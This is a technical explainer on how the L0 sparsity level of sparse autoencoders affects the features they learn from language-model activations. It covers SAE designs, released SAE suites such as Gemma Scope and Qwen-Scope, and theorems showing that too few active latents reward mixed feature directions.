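# How the sparsity level of a sparse autoencoder changes the features it finds

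## What L0 is and how it is set

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model to find the concepts the model represents. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one of its layers for one token (a word or a piece of a word). The SAE rebuilds that list as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, which it learns during training. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. The SAE's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Widths range from a few hundred to tens of millions, while L0 is far smaller. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives 32 to 150 as the common range for one popular design.

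The name comes from the L0 norm, which counts the non-zero entries of a vector. If $a(x)$ stands for the latents' activations on an input $x$, then L0 is the expected count over the data:

$$\text{L0} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert a(x)\rVert_0$$

A lower L0 means a sparser SAE, which must reconstruct each activation from fewer latents. Researchers treat the latents as candidates for the concepts inside a model, so it matters whether changing L0 changes which concepts the latents represent. If it does, part of what researchers infer about the model results from a training setting.

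### Why a sparse dictionary

Sparse autoencoders assume that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) proposed. Under this assumption, if the concepts present on an input have directions $f_1, f_2, \dots$ and strengths $m_1, m_2, \dots$, the activation is the sum $m_1 f_1 + m_2 f_2 + \dots$. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. A network can therefore represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, which the paper calls superposition. This causes interference, where the presence of one concept makes others with nearby directions look slightly present too.

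That drawback is tolerable only if few concepts are present at once. In a small demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each concept was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same toy model and measures sparsity by the mean number of concepts active per input, which is the model's counterpart to an SAE's L0. In synthetic data, the experimenter decides which concepts are present and so knows this number exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call it the true L0 in *Sparse but Wrong*.

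Sparsity also makes it possible to undo superposition. Recovering thousands of feature strengths from a few hundred numbers is generally impossible, but it often becomes possible when nearly all the strengths are zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) therefore looked for a set of directions such that every activation is a combination of only a few of them, a problem mathematicians had long studied as sparse dictionary learning. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried several of the classic methods before settling on the SAE, because it scales to very large datasets and because they worried that a stronger method might find structure that the language model itself cannot access.

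Much of the early literature uses the word "feature" both for what the model represents and for what the SAE learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso distinguish the two, and it is hard to discuss L0 without doing so. A feature is a concept that the model is assumed to represent as a direction. A latent is one entry in an SAE's dictionary, and it may or may not match a feature. The definition of a feature is still unsettled. Elhage and colleagues note that "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two, but they offer three working definitions without committing to any. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

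### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of latent activations $a$, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder subtracts a constant offset $b_{\text{dec}}$, multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per latent and adds a second offset, which gives every latent a provisional score. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one latent, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its activation. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce a loss, typically of the form

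$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(a)$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, $S$ penalises activations that are not sparse, and the coefficient $\lambda$ fixes how heavily the penalty weighs. Some designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. One or the other is necessary, because an SAE with more latents than the activation has dimensions could otherwise copy its input perfectly and find no structure in it at all.

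### From L1 penalties to learned thresholds

The SAEs of Bricken and colleagues use an L1 penalty. Here $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative scores with zero, and $S(a)$ is the sum of the activations. Penalizing this sum rather than the number of active latents gives gradient descent a slope to follow, since the number stays flat under small changes to the weights. With this penalty, the researcher does not choose L0 directly, but picks $\lambda$, trains the SAE and then counts the active latents.

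The L1 sum penalizes large activations as well as numerous ones. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a single latent that should have activation 1, with $\lambda = 1$. The loss is $(1-a)^2 + a$, which is smallest at $a = 1/2$, so the latent activates at half the correct strength. This is called shrinkage. Their remedy, the gated SAE, uses one part of the encoder to determine which latents are active and another to estimate how strongly, and it applies the penalty only to the first part. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for comparable reconstruction, so the same L0 can limit reconstruction more in one design than in another.

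TopK removes the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ highest-scoring latents on each token, setting the rest to zero. L0 is therefore $k$, which the researcher chooses before training. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used TopK to train a 16-million-latent SAE on activations from GPT-4. TopK's drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, so a comma gets as many as a word that carries much more meaning.

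*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes a method that fixes only the average number of active latents per token. BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ highest scores across a batch of $n$ tokens, so the average is $k$ but the count can vary from token to token. In one trained SAE, the count ranged from a single latent on some tokens to more than 80 on others. It was lowest on the marker that opens each text, where the activation holds little information. A token's latents should not depend on which other tokens are in its batch, so after training a single threshold is used instead, and any score above it counts as active. This threshold is one reason the target L0 used in training can differ from the realised L0 measured afterwards, since it is set from the training data and more or fewer scores may exceed it on other text.

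*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent $i$ its own trained threshold $\theta_i$. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and scores below it become zero. The penalty is $\lambda\lVert a\rVert_0$, or $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. Because this count provides no useful gradient, the method uses the scores close to a threshold to estimate how the *expected* loss would change if the threshold moved slightly. Under the resulting formula, a threshold settles where the weakest activations it admits reduce squared error by $\lambda$ on average, which equals the penalty for one active latent.

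However, researchers cannot tell in advance what L0 a given sparsity penalty will produce. For comparisons at L0 values of 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs with penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, but with 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Anyone who wants a particular L0 from this design has to train several SAEs and keep the one that comes closest. Bussmann and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons made this way because the SAEs' actual L0 values differed noticeably.

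Matryoshka training changes the reconstruction objective and can be combined with any of these rules. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$. It trains the first $m_1$ latents to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, the first $m_2$ to do the same, and so on up to the full width. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions. The earliest latents take part in every reconstruction, so they tend to represent general concepts, while later ones can specialise. This makes the full reconstruction slightly less accurate. The paper's experiments on Gemma 2 2B combine Matryoshka training with BatchTopK, so L0 still has to be chosen.

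### "Canada" with four latents and with two

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a model's activation on the token "Canada" might be a sum of features such as "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Suppose only these four features are present, each with strength 1, and their directions $f_1, \dots, f_4$ are perpendicular and of length 1. The activation is then $x = f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + f_4$. An SAE with one latent per feature and four active latents reconstructs it exactly.

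If only two latents can be active and their directions stay the same, the best the SAE can do is reconstruct two of the four features, such as "country" and "noun", for a squared error of 2. But training can change the directions. Suppose one latent points along $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between "country" and "North America", and another along $(f_3 + f_4)/\sqrt{2}$. With both active at strength $\sqrt{2}$, their sum is exactly $x$ and the error is zero. On this token, the SAE therefore has a lower error when its latents combine features than when each latent matches a single feature.

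The blended latent does worse on "Japan", a country outside North America. Its best reconstruction is half of "country" and half of "North America", which leaves an error of 1/2 in those two directions, whereas a pure "country" latent would leave none. Whether the blend lowers the error over a whole corpus therefore depends on how often the two features occur together.

*Mixing* occurs when a latent's direction contains parts of several features. *Hedging* is the mixing of correlated features that occurs when the SAE has too few latents, or too few active ones, to represent them separately. In *absorption*, a general latent fails to fire where a more specific latent has taken over its direction. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short" because a latent for that word fires instead. In *splitting*, several narrower latents represent one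 concept, as when separate latents for commas, periods and question marks replace a single "punctuation mark" latent.

### Deciding whether two dictionaries share a feature

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE at L0 = 20 and another at L0 = 100 on the same layer of the same model, and wants to know whether both have a latent for "country". The quickest check is to compare decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In synthetic data, cosine similarity can also compare a latent with the true feature.

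A second check is to compare when the latents fire. Bricken and colleagues needed it because they were comparing SAEs from two separately trained language models, whose activation spaces share no common axes. They took a latent that responds to Arabic script and searched the other model's dictionary for the latent whose activations correlated best with its own over about 41 million tokens. The best match had a correlation of 0.91 and also responded to Arabic script.

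They also compared how the two latents affect the model's output. Both made Arabic characters more likely as the next token, and subtracting one from the activations had a similar effect to subtracting the other. Barez and colleagues use this kind of test to set three requirements for a latent: removing it should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the concept, and it should not affect other concepts.

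The three kinds of evidence can disagree. A latent that has suffered absorption may keep nearly the same direction but fail to fire on some tokens where it should. A mixed latent may fire on mostly the same tokens as a clean one but also add a second concept to the output. Barez and colleagues report that retraining an SAE with a different random seed often reproduces fewer than half of its features, though frequent and clear-cut ones are more stable. A mismatch between the L0 = 20 dictionary and the L0 = 100 dictionary therefore means little until one knows how much two L0 = 20 dictionaries trained with different seeds differ. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka training does not ensure that the same features return across runs or sparsity levels.

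The features an SAE finds can also depend on its width, the number of latents in the dictionary, which is set separately from L0, the number that may be active on one token. At a width of 16,384 and an L0 of 32, the average latent fires on one token in 512. Widening the dictionary to 131,072 latents at the same L0 lowers the average to one token in 4,096, which favours narrower concepts. Raising L0 to 256 as well returns the average to one in 512, but each token then has eight times as many active latents. Bussmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which doubling the width produced a dictionary where only a third of the latents stood for new concepts, while the rest represented existing concepts more sparsely. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited width and one active latent per token could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct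 perfectly, with no structure. If a comparison changes width and L0 together, we cannot tell which of them altered the latents.

### A free choice or a right value

In most of the papers that introduced these designs, L0 is a choice. Researchers train SAEs at a range of L0 values, plot reconstruction error against L0, and consider a design better if its curve is lower. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe sparsity and faithful reconstruction as two objectives "in tension", which leaves the user to choose the balance between them. Not every L0 is usable, because latents become dense and hard to interpret when L0 is very high. But on this view, no L0 within the sparse range is more correct than another. Barez and colleagues advise regarding an SAE's output as one valid approximate decomposition among several, which is consistent with this view, although their advice is not specifically about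 L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value. If a model has a definite set of features, and some number of them are present on an average token, then an SAE with an L0 below that number cannot give each feature its own latent and will mix them, as with "Canada". They argue that too high an L0 also mixes features. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. Based on synthetic models, they also conclude that the sparsity–reconstruction curve is not a sound way to rank SAEs.

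Much of the disagreement is about whether a language model has a true L0 at all. In synthetic data, researchers specify the features themselves, so they know the true L0. No such list of features is available for a language model, and there may be no single correct L0 if the model's concepts blend into one another or form hierarchies with no natural bottom level. Organisations that publish SAEs have still had to choose values, and several have released SAEs of the same width at two or more values of L0.

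## Released suites that offer several sparsity levels

Training SAEs for a large language model takes a lot of computing power, so many researchers download SAEs that others have trained. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, using over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. They released more than 2,000 JumpReLU SAEs, which cover every layer of the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

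In the 2B and 9B models, each layer has SAEs at three sites: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running total that the next layer reads. There are a little over 400 combinations of model, layer, site and width, but about five times as many SAEs, because the combinations come at several values of L0.

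Lieberum and colleagues obtained those values by varying the penalty coefficient $\lambda$, so the values may differ between layers and widths. At layer 20 of the 9B model, for example, $\lambda = 6 \times 10^{-4}$ gave an L0 of about 50. They plot the results as sparsity–reconstruction curves and note that researchers have no agreed measure of SAE quality, which is a reason to publish several sparsity levels and let users choose.

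### Gemma Scope 2 and its target L0

Google followed this in December 2025 with a suite for its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) chose the L0 values in advance. At every layer and site, they trained SAEs with widths of 16k and 256k, each with L0 targets of 10 and 100. At four layers in each model, roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through, they also trained SAEs with targets of 10, 50 and 150 at widths of 16k, 64k and 256k. For the residual stream at these layers, they added a width of 1m (about a million latents), which makes 12 combinations of width and target per layer. Together, the two sets provide four targets to compare at these layers, 10, 50, 100 and 150, for widths of 16k and 256k.

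To reach a chosen target $L_0^\star$, the method replaces the usual JumpReLU penalty, $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, with a quadratic one:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\big(\lVert a(x)\rVert_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

The usual penalty always favours fewer active latents. The quadratic penalty is zero at the target and grows in both directions, so it also discourages an SAE from using too few. If $n$ is the number of active latents, the slope of the penalty is

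$$\frac{4\lambda\,(n - L_0^\star)}{L_0^\star}$$

This slope depends on the relative distance from the target, so the slope for an SAE 10% above its target is $0.4\lambda$ whether the target is 10 or 150. McDougall and colleagues say that the factor $2/L_0^\star$ makes the slope at twice the target roughly match the usual penalty's slope of $\lambda$. In the printed formula, however, the slope at that point is $4\lambda$. A factor of $1/(2L_0^\star)$ would give the match they describe, so the formula may contain a misprint. The difference changes the strength of the penalty for a given $\lambda$ but not the target.

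Even with this penalty, the realised L0 can differ from the target. At the target the penalty has no slope, while one more active latent would usually still reduce the reconstruction error. Suppose that it reduces the squared error by $r$. Training then settles where the two effects balance:

$$n = L_0^\star\left(1 + \frac{r}{4\lambda}\right)$$

If $r$ is $0.4\lambda$, an SAE with a target of 100 ends up with an L0 of 110. An extra latent usually helps more when few are active, so the relative overshoot should be largest at the lowest target. This account is simplified because training also penalizes latents that fire very often, which pulls L0 down.

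There is a further ambiguity in how the formula treats individual tokens. If training squares the gap for each token separately, as printed, then the average penalty equals

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\Big[(\text{L0} - L_0^\star)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\big(\lVert a(x)\rVert_0\big)\Big]$$

The variance term would push all tokens towards using the same number of latents, much as TopK does, which would reduce one of JumpReLU's advantages. Squaring the gap for the batch average would avoid this, and it fits better with the paper's stated aim of reaching a particular *expected* sparsity.

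### Labels and realised values

Users who download these SAEs choose between labels. In Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card for the instruction-tuned 4B model, "small" means a target L0 of 10–20, "medium" means 30–60 and "large" means 60–150. Google has elsewhere given the top range as 90–150. Both versions of the top range describe the same settings, because the only targets above 60 that McDougall and colleagues list are 100 and 150.

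The ranges are harder to reconcile with the single targets in the paper. Overshoot could explain why SAEs with a target of 10 carry a label that extends to 20, but not why "medium" starts at 30 when the listed target is 50. Either the targets varied more than the paper's list suggests, or the ranges partly describe the values the SAEs actually reached.

Two SAEs that both count as "large" on the card could therefore differ in L0 by a factor of 2.5. The configuration file that Google supplies with each SAE gives its exact L0, and a comparison between SAEs should report that figure along with the label.

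### Qwen-Scope and suites with one sparsity

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) introduces a suite of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. It covers both dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. The suite uses TopK SAEs, whose sparsity is set directly by choosing $k$. According to an online summary, *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals*, there are 14 groups of SAEs across seven models, with $k$ set to either 50 or 100.

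The clearest pair of suites with different sparsity levels is for Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen offers SAEs with 81,920 latents and $k = 50$ for all 64 layers of this model, and AI Beat's *qwen scope saes* (2026) describes SAEs with the same width and number of layers but $k = 100$. A user can double L0 while keeping the model, layer and width the same. Qwen also lists SAEs with $k = 50$ for the 9B model at a width of 65,536, and for the 2B model at 32,768. In all three models, the SAE width is 16 times the length of the activation.

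The mixture-of-experts models may not allow such a clean comparison. Qwen lists a width of 131,072 with $k = 100$ for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the online summary also lists a narrower width of 32K for these models. The fourteen groups cover seven models, an average of two per model. If each mixture-of-experts model has two groups, one for each width, then no width is available at two sparsity levels, and any comparison between the groups would also change the width and everything that depends on it.

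Llama Scope, a 2024 suite for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, has one sparsity level per width. It is useful for comparing latents across layers or widths, but studying how L0 affects them requires training more SAEs.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, also used a single default sparsity, but trained five standard SAEs with $k = 64$ for each of ten language models. The five SAEs differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. A latent counted as shared if the other SAE had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. In five of the models, only 47–63% of latents were shared between seeds, which gives a rough baseline for judging mismatches between SAEs with different L0 values.

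| Suite | Models | Widths | L0 settings | Extra seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | 16k to 1m | Several per site, from different values of $\lambda$ | None listed |
| Gemma Scope 2, every layer | Gemma 3 270M to 27B | 16k, 256k | Targets of 10 and 100 | None listed |
| Gemma Scope 2, four layers per model | Gemma 3 270M to 27B | 16k, 64k, 256k; also 1m for the residual stream | Targets of 10, 50 and 150 | For one combination of width and L0 |
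| Qwen-Scope, dense | Five models, 1.7B to 27B | 16 times the activation length | $k$ = 50 or 100 | None listed |
| Qwen-Scope, mixture-of-experts | 30B-A3B and 35B-A3B | 32K and a larger width | $k$ = 50 or 100 | None listed |
| SAEs of Delisle and Tan | Ten models | 4 times the activation length | $k$ = 64 | Five seeds per model |

### What a comparison can isolate

Of these suites, Gemma Scope 2's four-layer grid best separates the effect of L0 from that of width. It shows the effect of L0 across 64k-latent dictionaries with targets of 10, 50 and 150, and the effect of width across dictionaries of different sizes with a target of 50. The grid also includes two dictionaries that differ in both L0 and width but have nearly the same average firing rate per latent. The average latent fires on one token in 1,638 with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 10, and on one in 1,748 with 262,144 latents and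 an L0 of 150. If latents became narrower only because each fired less often, these two dictionaries should contain concepts of similar breadth.

McDougall and colleagues provide extra random seeds for only one combination of width and L0 in the four-layer set. Researchers can use these to estimate chance variation, meaning how much two dictionaries differ when only the seed changes, but they must assume that the estimate applies to the other combinations. It may not, because a dictionary that has to reconstruct activations from 10 latents could be more or less stable across seeds than one that can use 150. That difference in stability could look like an effect of L0.

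The SAEs for the instruction-tuned models do not solve this problem, because McDougall and colleagues started from the SAEs for the corresponding pretrained models and continued training them on chat data. Each new SAE inherited most of its structure from the pretrained model's SAE, so finding the same difference between an L0 of 10 and an L0 of 100 in both versions would not be independent confirmation.

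Other training choices can vary along with L0 or width. In the first Gemma Scope, the 16k SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, the 1m SAEs on 16 billion and all others on 8 billion, so the narrowest and widest dictionaries also differ in training length. Gemma Scope 2 largely kept the earlier training procedure, so its SAEs may differ in the same way. Lieberum and colleagues also trained a series for studying width, from 16k to 524k latents, but they matched the SAEs by $\lambda$, so a user has to select them by measured L0 before attributing a difference to width.

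Comparisons at a single width avoid most of these problems, but not all. In the first Gemma Scope, several training jobs read from a shared stream of stored activations, and a job that fell behind could pick up the missed batches later. Two SAEs with different $\lambda$ may therefore not have seen the same data in the same order. Gemma Scope 2 gave a few SAEs a final round of training to preserve the language model's predictions as well as its activations. Either both SAEs in a comparison should have had this extra round or neither should.

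The same training setting can also affect SAEs differently depending on their L0. McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive version of their penalty on frequent latents eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 150, the average latent fires on about 0.9% of tokens, so that limit is about 11 times the average, compared with 164 times at an L0 of 10. The penalty probably interferes more with the denser SAE, where a general latent is more likely to approach the limit, so it could cause some of the difference between the two SAEs.

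Comparing L0 values *between* suites is even riskier. Suites differ in language model, SAE design, and how they handle massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few positions of the activation on certain tokens. These values can make a single direction account for most of the variation in the data. Delisle and Tan found that, in GPT-2 and two other models, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents to reconstruct this direction when a token had massive activations. Its L0 was still 64, but only about one latent was left to represent the rest of the token's content.

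Qwen-Scope was trained on data from which extremely large activations had been removed. This largely avoids the problem during training but creates another when the SAEs are used on unfiltered text. Delisle and Tan compared the share of variance that released SAEs leave unexplained overall with the share they leave unexplained outside the dominant direction. For Qwen-Scope on unfiltered text, the share outside the dominant direction was typically 99 times the overall share. The ratio fell to about 1.03 after they filtered out the extreme activations. It was typically 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and between 1.02 and 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. An L0 of 50 is therefore not an equivalent budget in Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2, and anyone comparing the two needs to know which tokens each figure includes.

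### Recommended and common values

For most purposes, Google recommends a "medium" L0 (30–60) and a width of 64k or 256k, though it notes that the best choice may depend on the task. Google bases this recommendation on usefulness and does not claim that a typical activation contains 30–60 features. The model card's sample code loads a 16k SAE with a "small" L0, so someone who copies it unchanged gets neither the recommended width nor the recommended sparsity. McDougall and colleagues found that higher L0 values improved reconstruction with little effect on automated interpretability scores.

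Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed the L0 values of public SAEs. They included every SAE that was listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and had an L0 reported in SAELens, a software library for training and loading SAEs. Most had an L0 below 100. The count covers the SAEs people have published, which may differ from the ones they use. A suite with SAEs at every layer also adds many entries to the count, even if its creators made only one decision about sparsity.

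The newer suites mostly stay in the same L0 range. Qwen-Scope stops at 100 and the highest target in Gemma Scope 2 is 150, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is around 200–250. Their estimate is for a different language model, so it does not show that these targets are too low. But if the correct values for Gemma 3 and Qwen are similar, every SAE in both suites is too sparse, and comparing them could show how latents change as L0 falls but not what happens when L0 is correct or too high.

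## Theory: why too few active latents reward mixed directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support their case for a correct L0 with two theorems about an L0 that is too low. In the "Canada" example, a latent halfway between two features lowered the error on one token and raised it on another. The theorems concern the balance of such gains and losses over all inputs.

Both proofs use a simplified SAE that has one latent per feature, no offsets, and TopK selection with $K$ active latents per token. Its weights are tied, so a latent's score is the projection of the activation onto that latent's decoder direction. The features are perpendicular to one another, and every direction has length 1.

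### Two features and one active latent

Suppose the data contain only two features. Feature $f_1$ occurs alone with probability $P_1$, $f_2$ occurs alone with probability $P_2$, and both occur together with probability $P_{12}$. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. One latent points along $f_2$, and the other points along

$$\frac{\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}}$$

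This latent matches $f_1$ exactly when $\alpha = 1$ and contains more of $f_2$ as $\alpha$ falls.

Take the case where each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. If only $f_2$ is present, its own latent reconstructs it perfectly. If only $f_1$ is present, the blended latent fires and brings in some $f_2$ that should not be there. If both are present, the blended latent fires again, and its error falls from 1 when it is pure to 0 when it is an even blend. The expected loss is

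$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\alpha)] = \frac{P_1(1-\alpha)^2 + P_{12}(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$$

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give an example with $P_1 = P_{12} = 0.4$ and $P_2 = 0$, so 20% of inputs contain neither feature. The pure latent makes no error when $f_1$ is alone but misses $f_2$ whenever the two occur together, so its expected loss is 0.4. A mixed latent with $\alpha = 0.6$ has an error of about 0.308 when $f_1$ is alone and 0.077 when both are present, which lowers the expected loss to about 0.154.

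They do not go on to find the minimum, but it takes only one more step. Let $\varepsilon = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is the amount of $f_2$ in the latent for each unit of $f_1$. The loss is lowest where

$$P_{12}\,\varepsilon^2 + P_1\,\varepsilon - P_{12} = 0$$

With equal probabilities, this becomes $\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon - 1 = 0$, so $\varepsilon \approx 0.618$. By coincidence, $\alpha$ is also about 0.618. The loss at this value is about 0.153, so the paper's choice of 0.6 was almost the best in this family.

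The same equation fills a gap in the published proof, which compares a pure latent with an even blend. The even blend has a lower loss only if $P_{12}$ is more than half of $P_1$. But $\varepsilon = 0$ never solves the equation when $P_{12}$ is above zero, so some mixing lowers the loss however rarely the features occur together. If they rarely do, the best amount of mixing is small, roughly $P_{12}/P_1$.

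### A composite latent can remove the error entirely

The minimum of 0.153 depends on keeping the other latent at $f_2$. In the worked example that latent is never selected, because $f_2$ never occurs alone and the blended latent always scores higher. The loss falls to zero if one latent instead points along $f_1$ and the other along the normalised sum $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. When $f_1$ is alone, the pure latent reconstructs it exactly. When both features are present, the composite latent scores higher and reconstructs their sum exactly. The best dictionary here therefore has one pure latent and one composite latent.

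This result supports the theorem's conclusion, since the best dictionary still contains a mixed direction, but it complicates the idea of a true L0. If the features are $f_1$ and $f_2$, the average input contains 1.2 of them. If they are $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, the average is 0.8. Both dictionaries describe the data perfectly, but the second is sparser. The experimenter can identify 1.2 as the true L0 only by knowing how the data were made. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point that correlated features can help to reconstruct one another, yet a method that looks for separate directions may count their merging as a failure.

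If $f_2$ sometimes occurs alone, no dictionary of two latents can reconstruct every input with one active at a time. Comparing the ways to divide the inputs between the latents shows that one pure latent and one blend still give the lowest loss. Suppose each feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs, both occur together on 20%, and neither occurs on 20%. Two pure latents give a loss of 0.2. If the latent for $f_2$ points along $f_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}f_1$ instead, its error is 0.2 both when $f_2$ is alone and when the features occur together, so the loss is $0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. Mixing halves the loss even though the features occur together less often than they would by chance (20% of inputs instead of 25%).

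### Any number of features

The more general theorem asks what happens near the dictionary in which every latent is pure. It takes one latent $i$ and tilts it slightly towards another feature $f_j$, leaving all the other latents alone:

$$l_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

Let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features on an input. The tilt changes the reconstruction only in the plane of $f_i$ and $f_j$. The proof divides the inputs into four events.

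| Event | What happens on the input | Squared error in the plane | Slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Latent $i$ is active; feature $j$ is present but TopK leaves its latent out | $(m_i\varepsilon - m_j)^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ | $-2m_i m_j$ |
| B | Both latents are active | $\varepsilon^2(m_i^2 + m_j^2)/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ | 0 |
| C | Latent $i$ is active; feature $j$ is absent | $\varepsilon^2 m_i^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ | 0 |
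| D | Latent $i$ is inactive | Does not depend on $\varepsilon$ | 0 |

Only event A changes the loss to first order, so the slope for the whole dataset is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,\mathbb{P}(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

In event A, the selection picks latent $i$ over latent $j$, so $m_i$ is at least as large as $m_j$ and both are positive. The slope is therefore negative, so a small tilt towards $f_j$ lowers the loss.

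The gain comes from inputs where feature $j$ would otherwise be missing from the reconstruction. With both strengths at 1 and a tilt of 0.1, the error in event A falls from 1 to about 0.80, while the error in event C rises from 0 to only about 0.01. This tilt is worthwhile if feature $j$ goes missing on more than one in 21 of the inputs where latent $i$ is active and latent $j$ is not. A smaller tilt is worthwhile at lower rates, because halving the tilt roughly halves the reduction in event A's error but quarters the increase in event C's.

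The pure dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the loss, so gradient descent moves away from the correct features at once, even if training starts from them. The same argument applies to every pair of features that can produce event A, so the loss pushes most latents to mix at the same time. The theorem does not determine how far the latents move or where they end up. If event A is rare, or feature $j$ is weak when event A occurs, the mixing may be too slight to matter.

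The proof wrongly assumes that scores never tie, and therefore that a tiny tilt cannot change which latents TopK selects. When an input has fewer than $K$ features, several latents tie at a score of zero, so TopK can select a tilted latent $i$ on inputs that contain feature $j$ but not feature $i$. This adds an error of $\varepsilon^2 m_j^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$, which has no first-order effect in $\varepsilon$, so the conclusion still holds.

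### Average L0 and crowded tokens

Event A can occur whenever some input has more than $K$ features. If $K$ is below the average number of features per input, such inputs must exist. But they can also exist when $K$ is at or above the average.

In the example where 30% of inputs contain each feature alone and 20% contain both, the average number of active features per input is $0.3 + 0.3 + 2 \times 0.2 = 1$. The SAE also has one active latent per input, so it matches the true L0, yet mixing halves its loss. Inputs with neither feature lower the average, so the true L0 need not be above 1 when the two features co-occur, contrary to what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write.

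With more features, the mismatch affects more inputs. Suppose there are five independent features and each is present on 40% of inputs. The average is two features per input, but only 35% of inputs have exactly two. About 32% have three or more, so a TopK SAE with $K = 2$ has to leave out at least one feature on each of them. The remaining 34% have fewer than two, which leaves at least one spare latent. To completely remove the pressure to mix features, $K$ would have to match the largest number of features on any input, and almost all inputs would then have spare latents.

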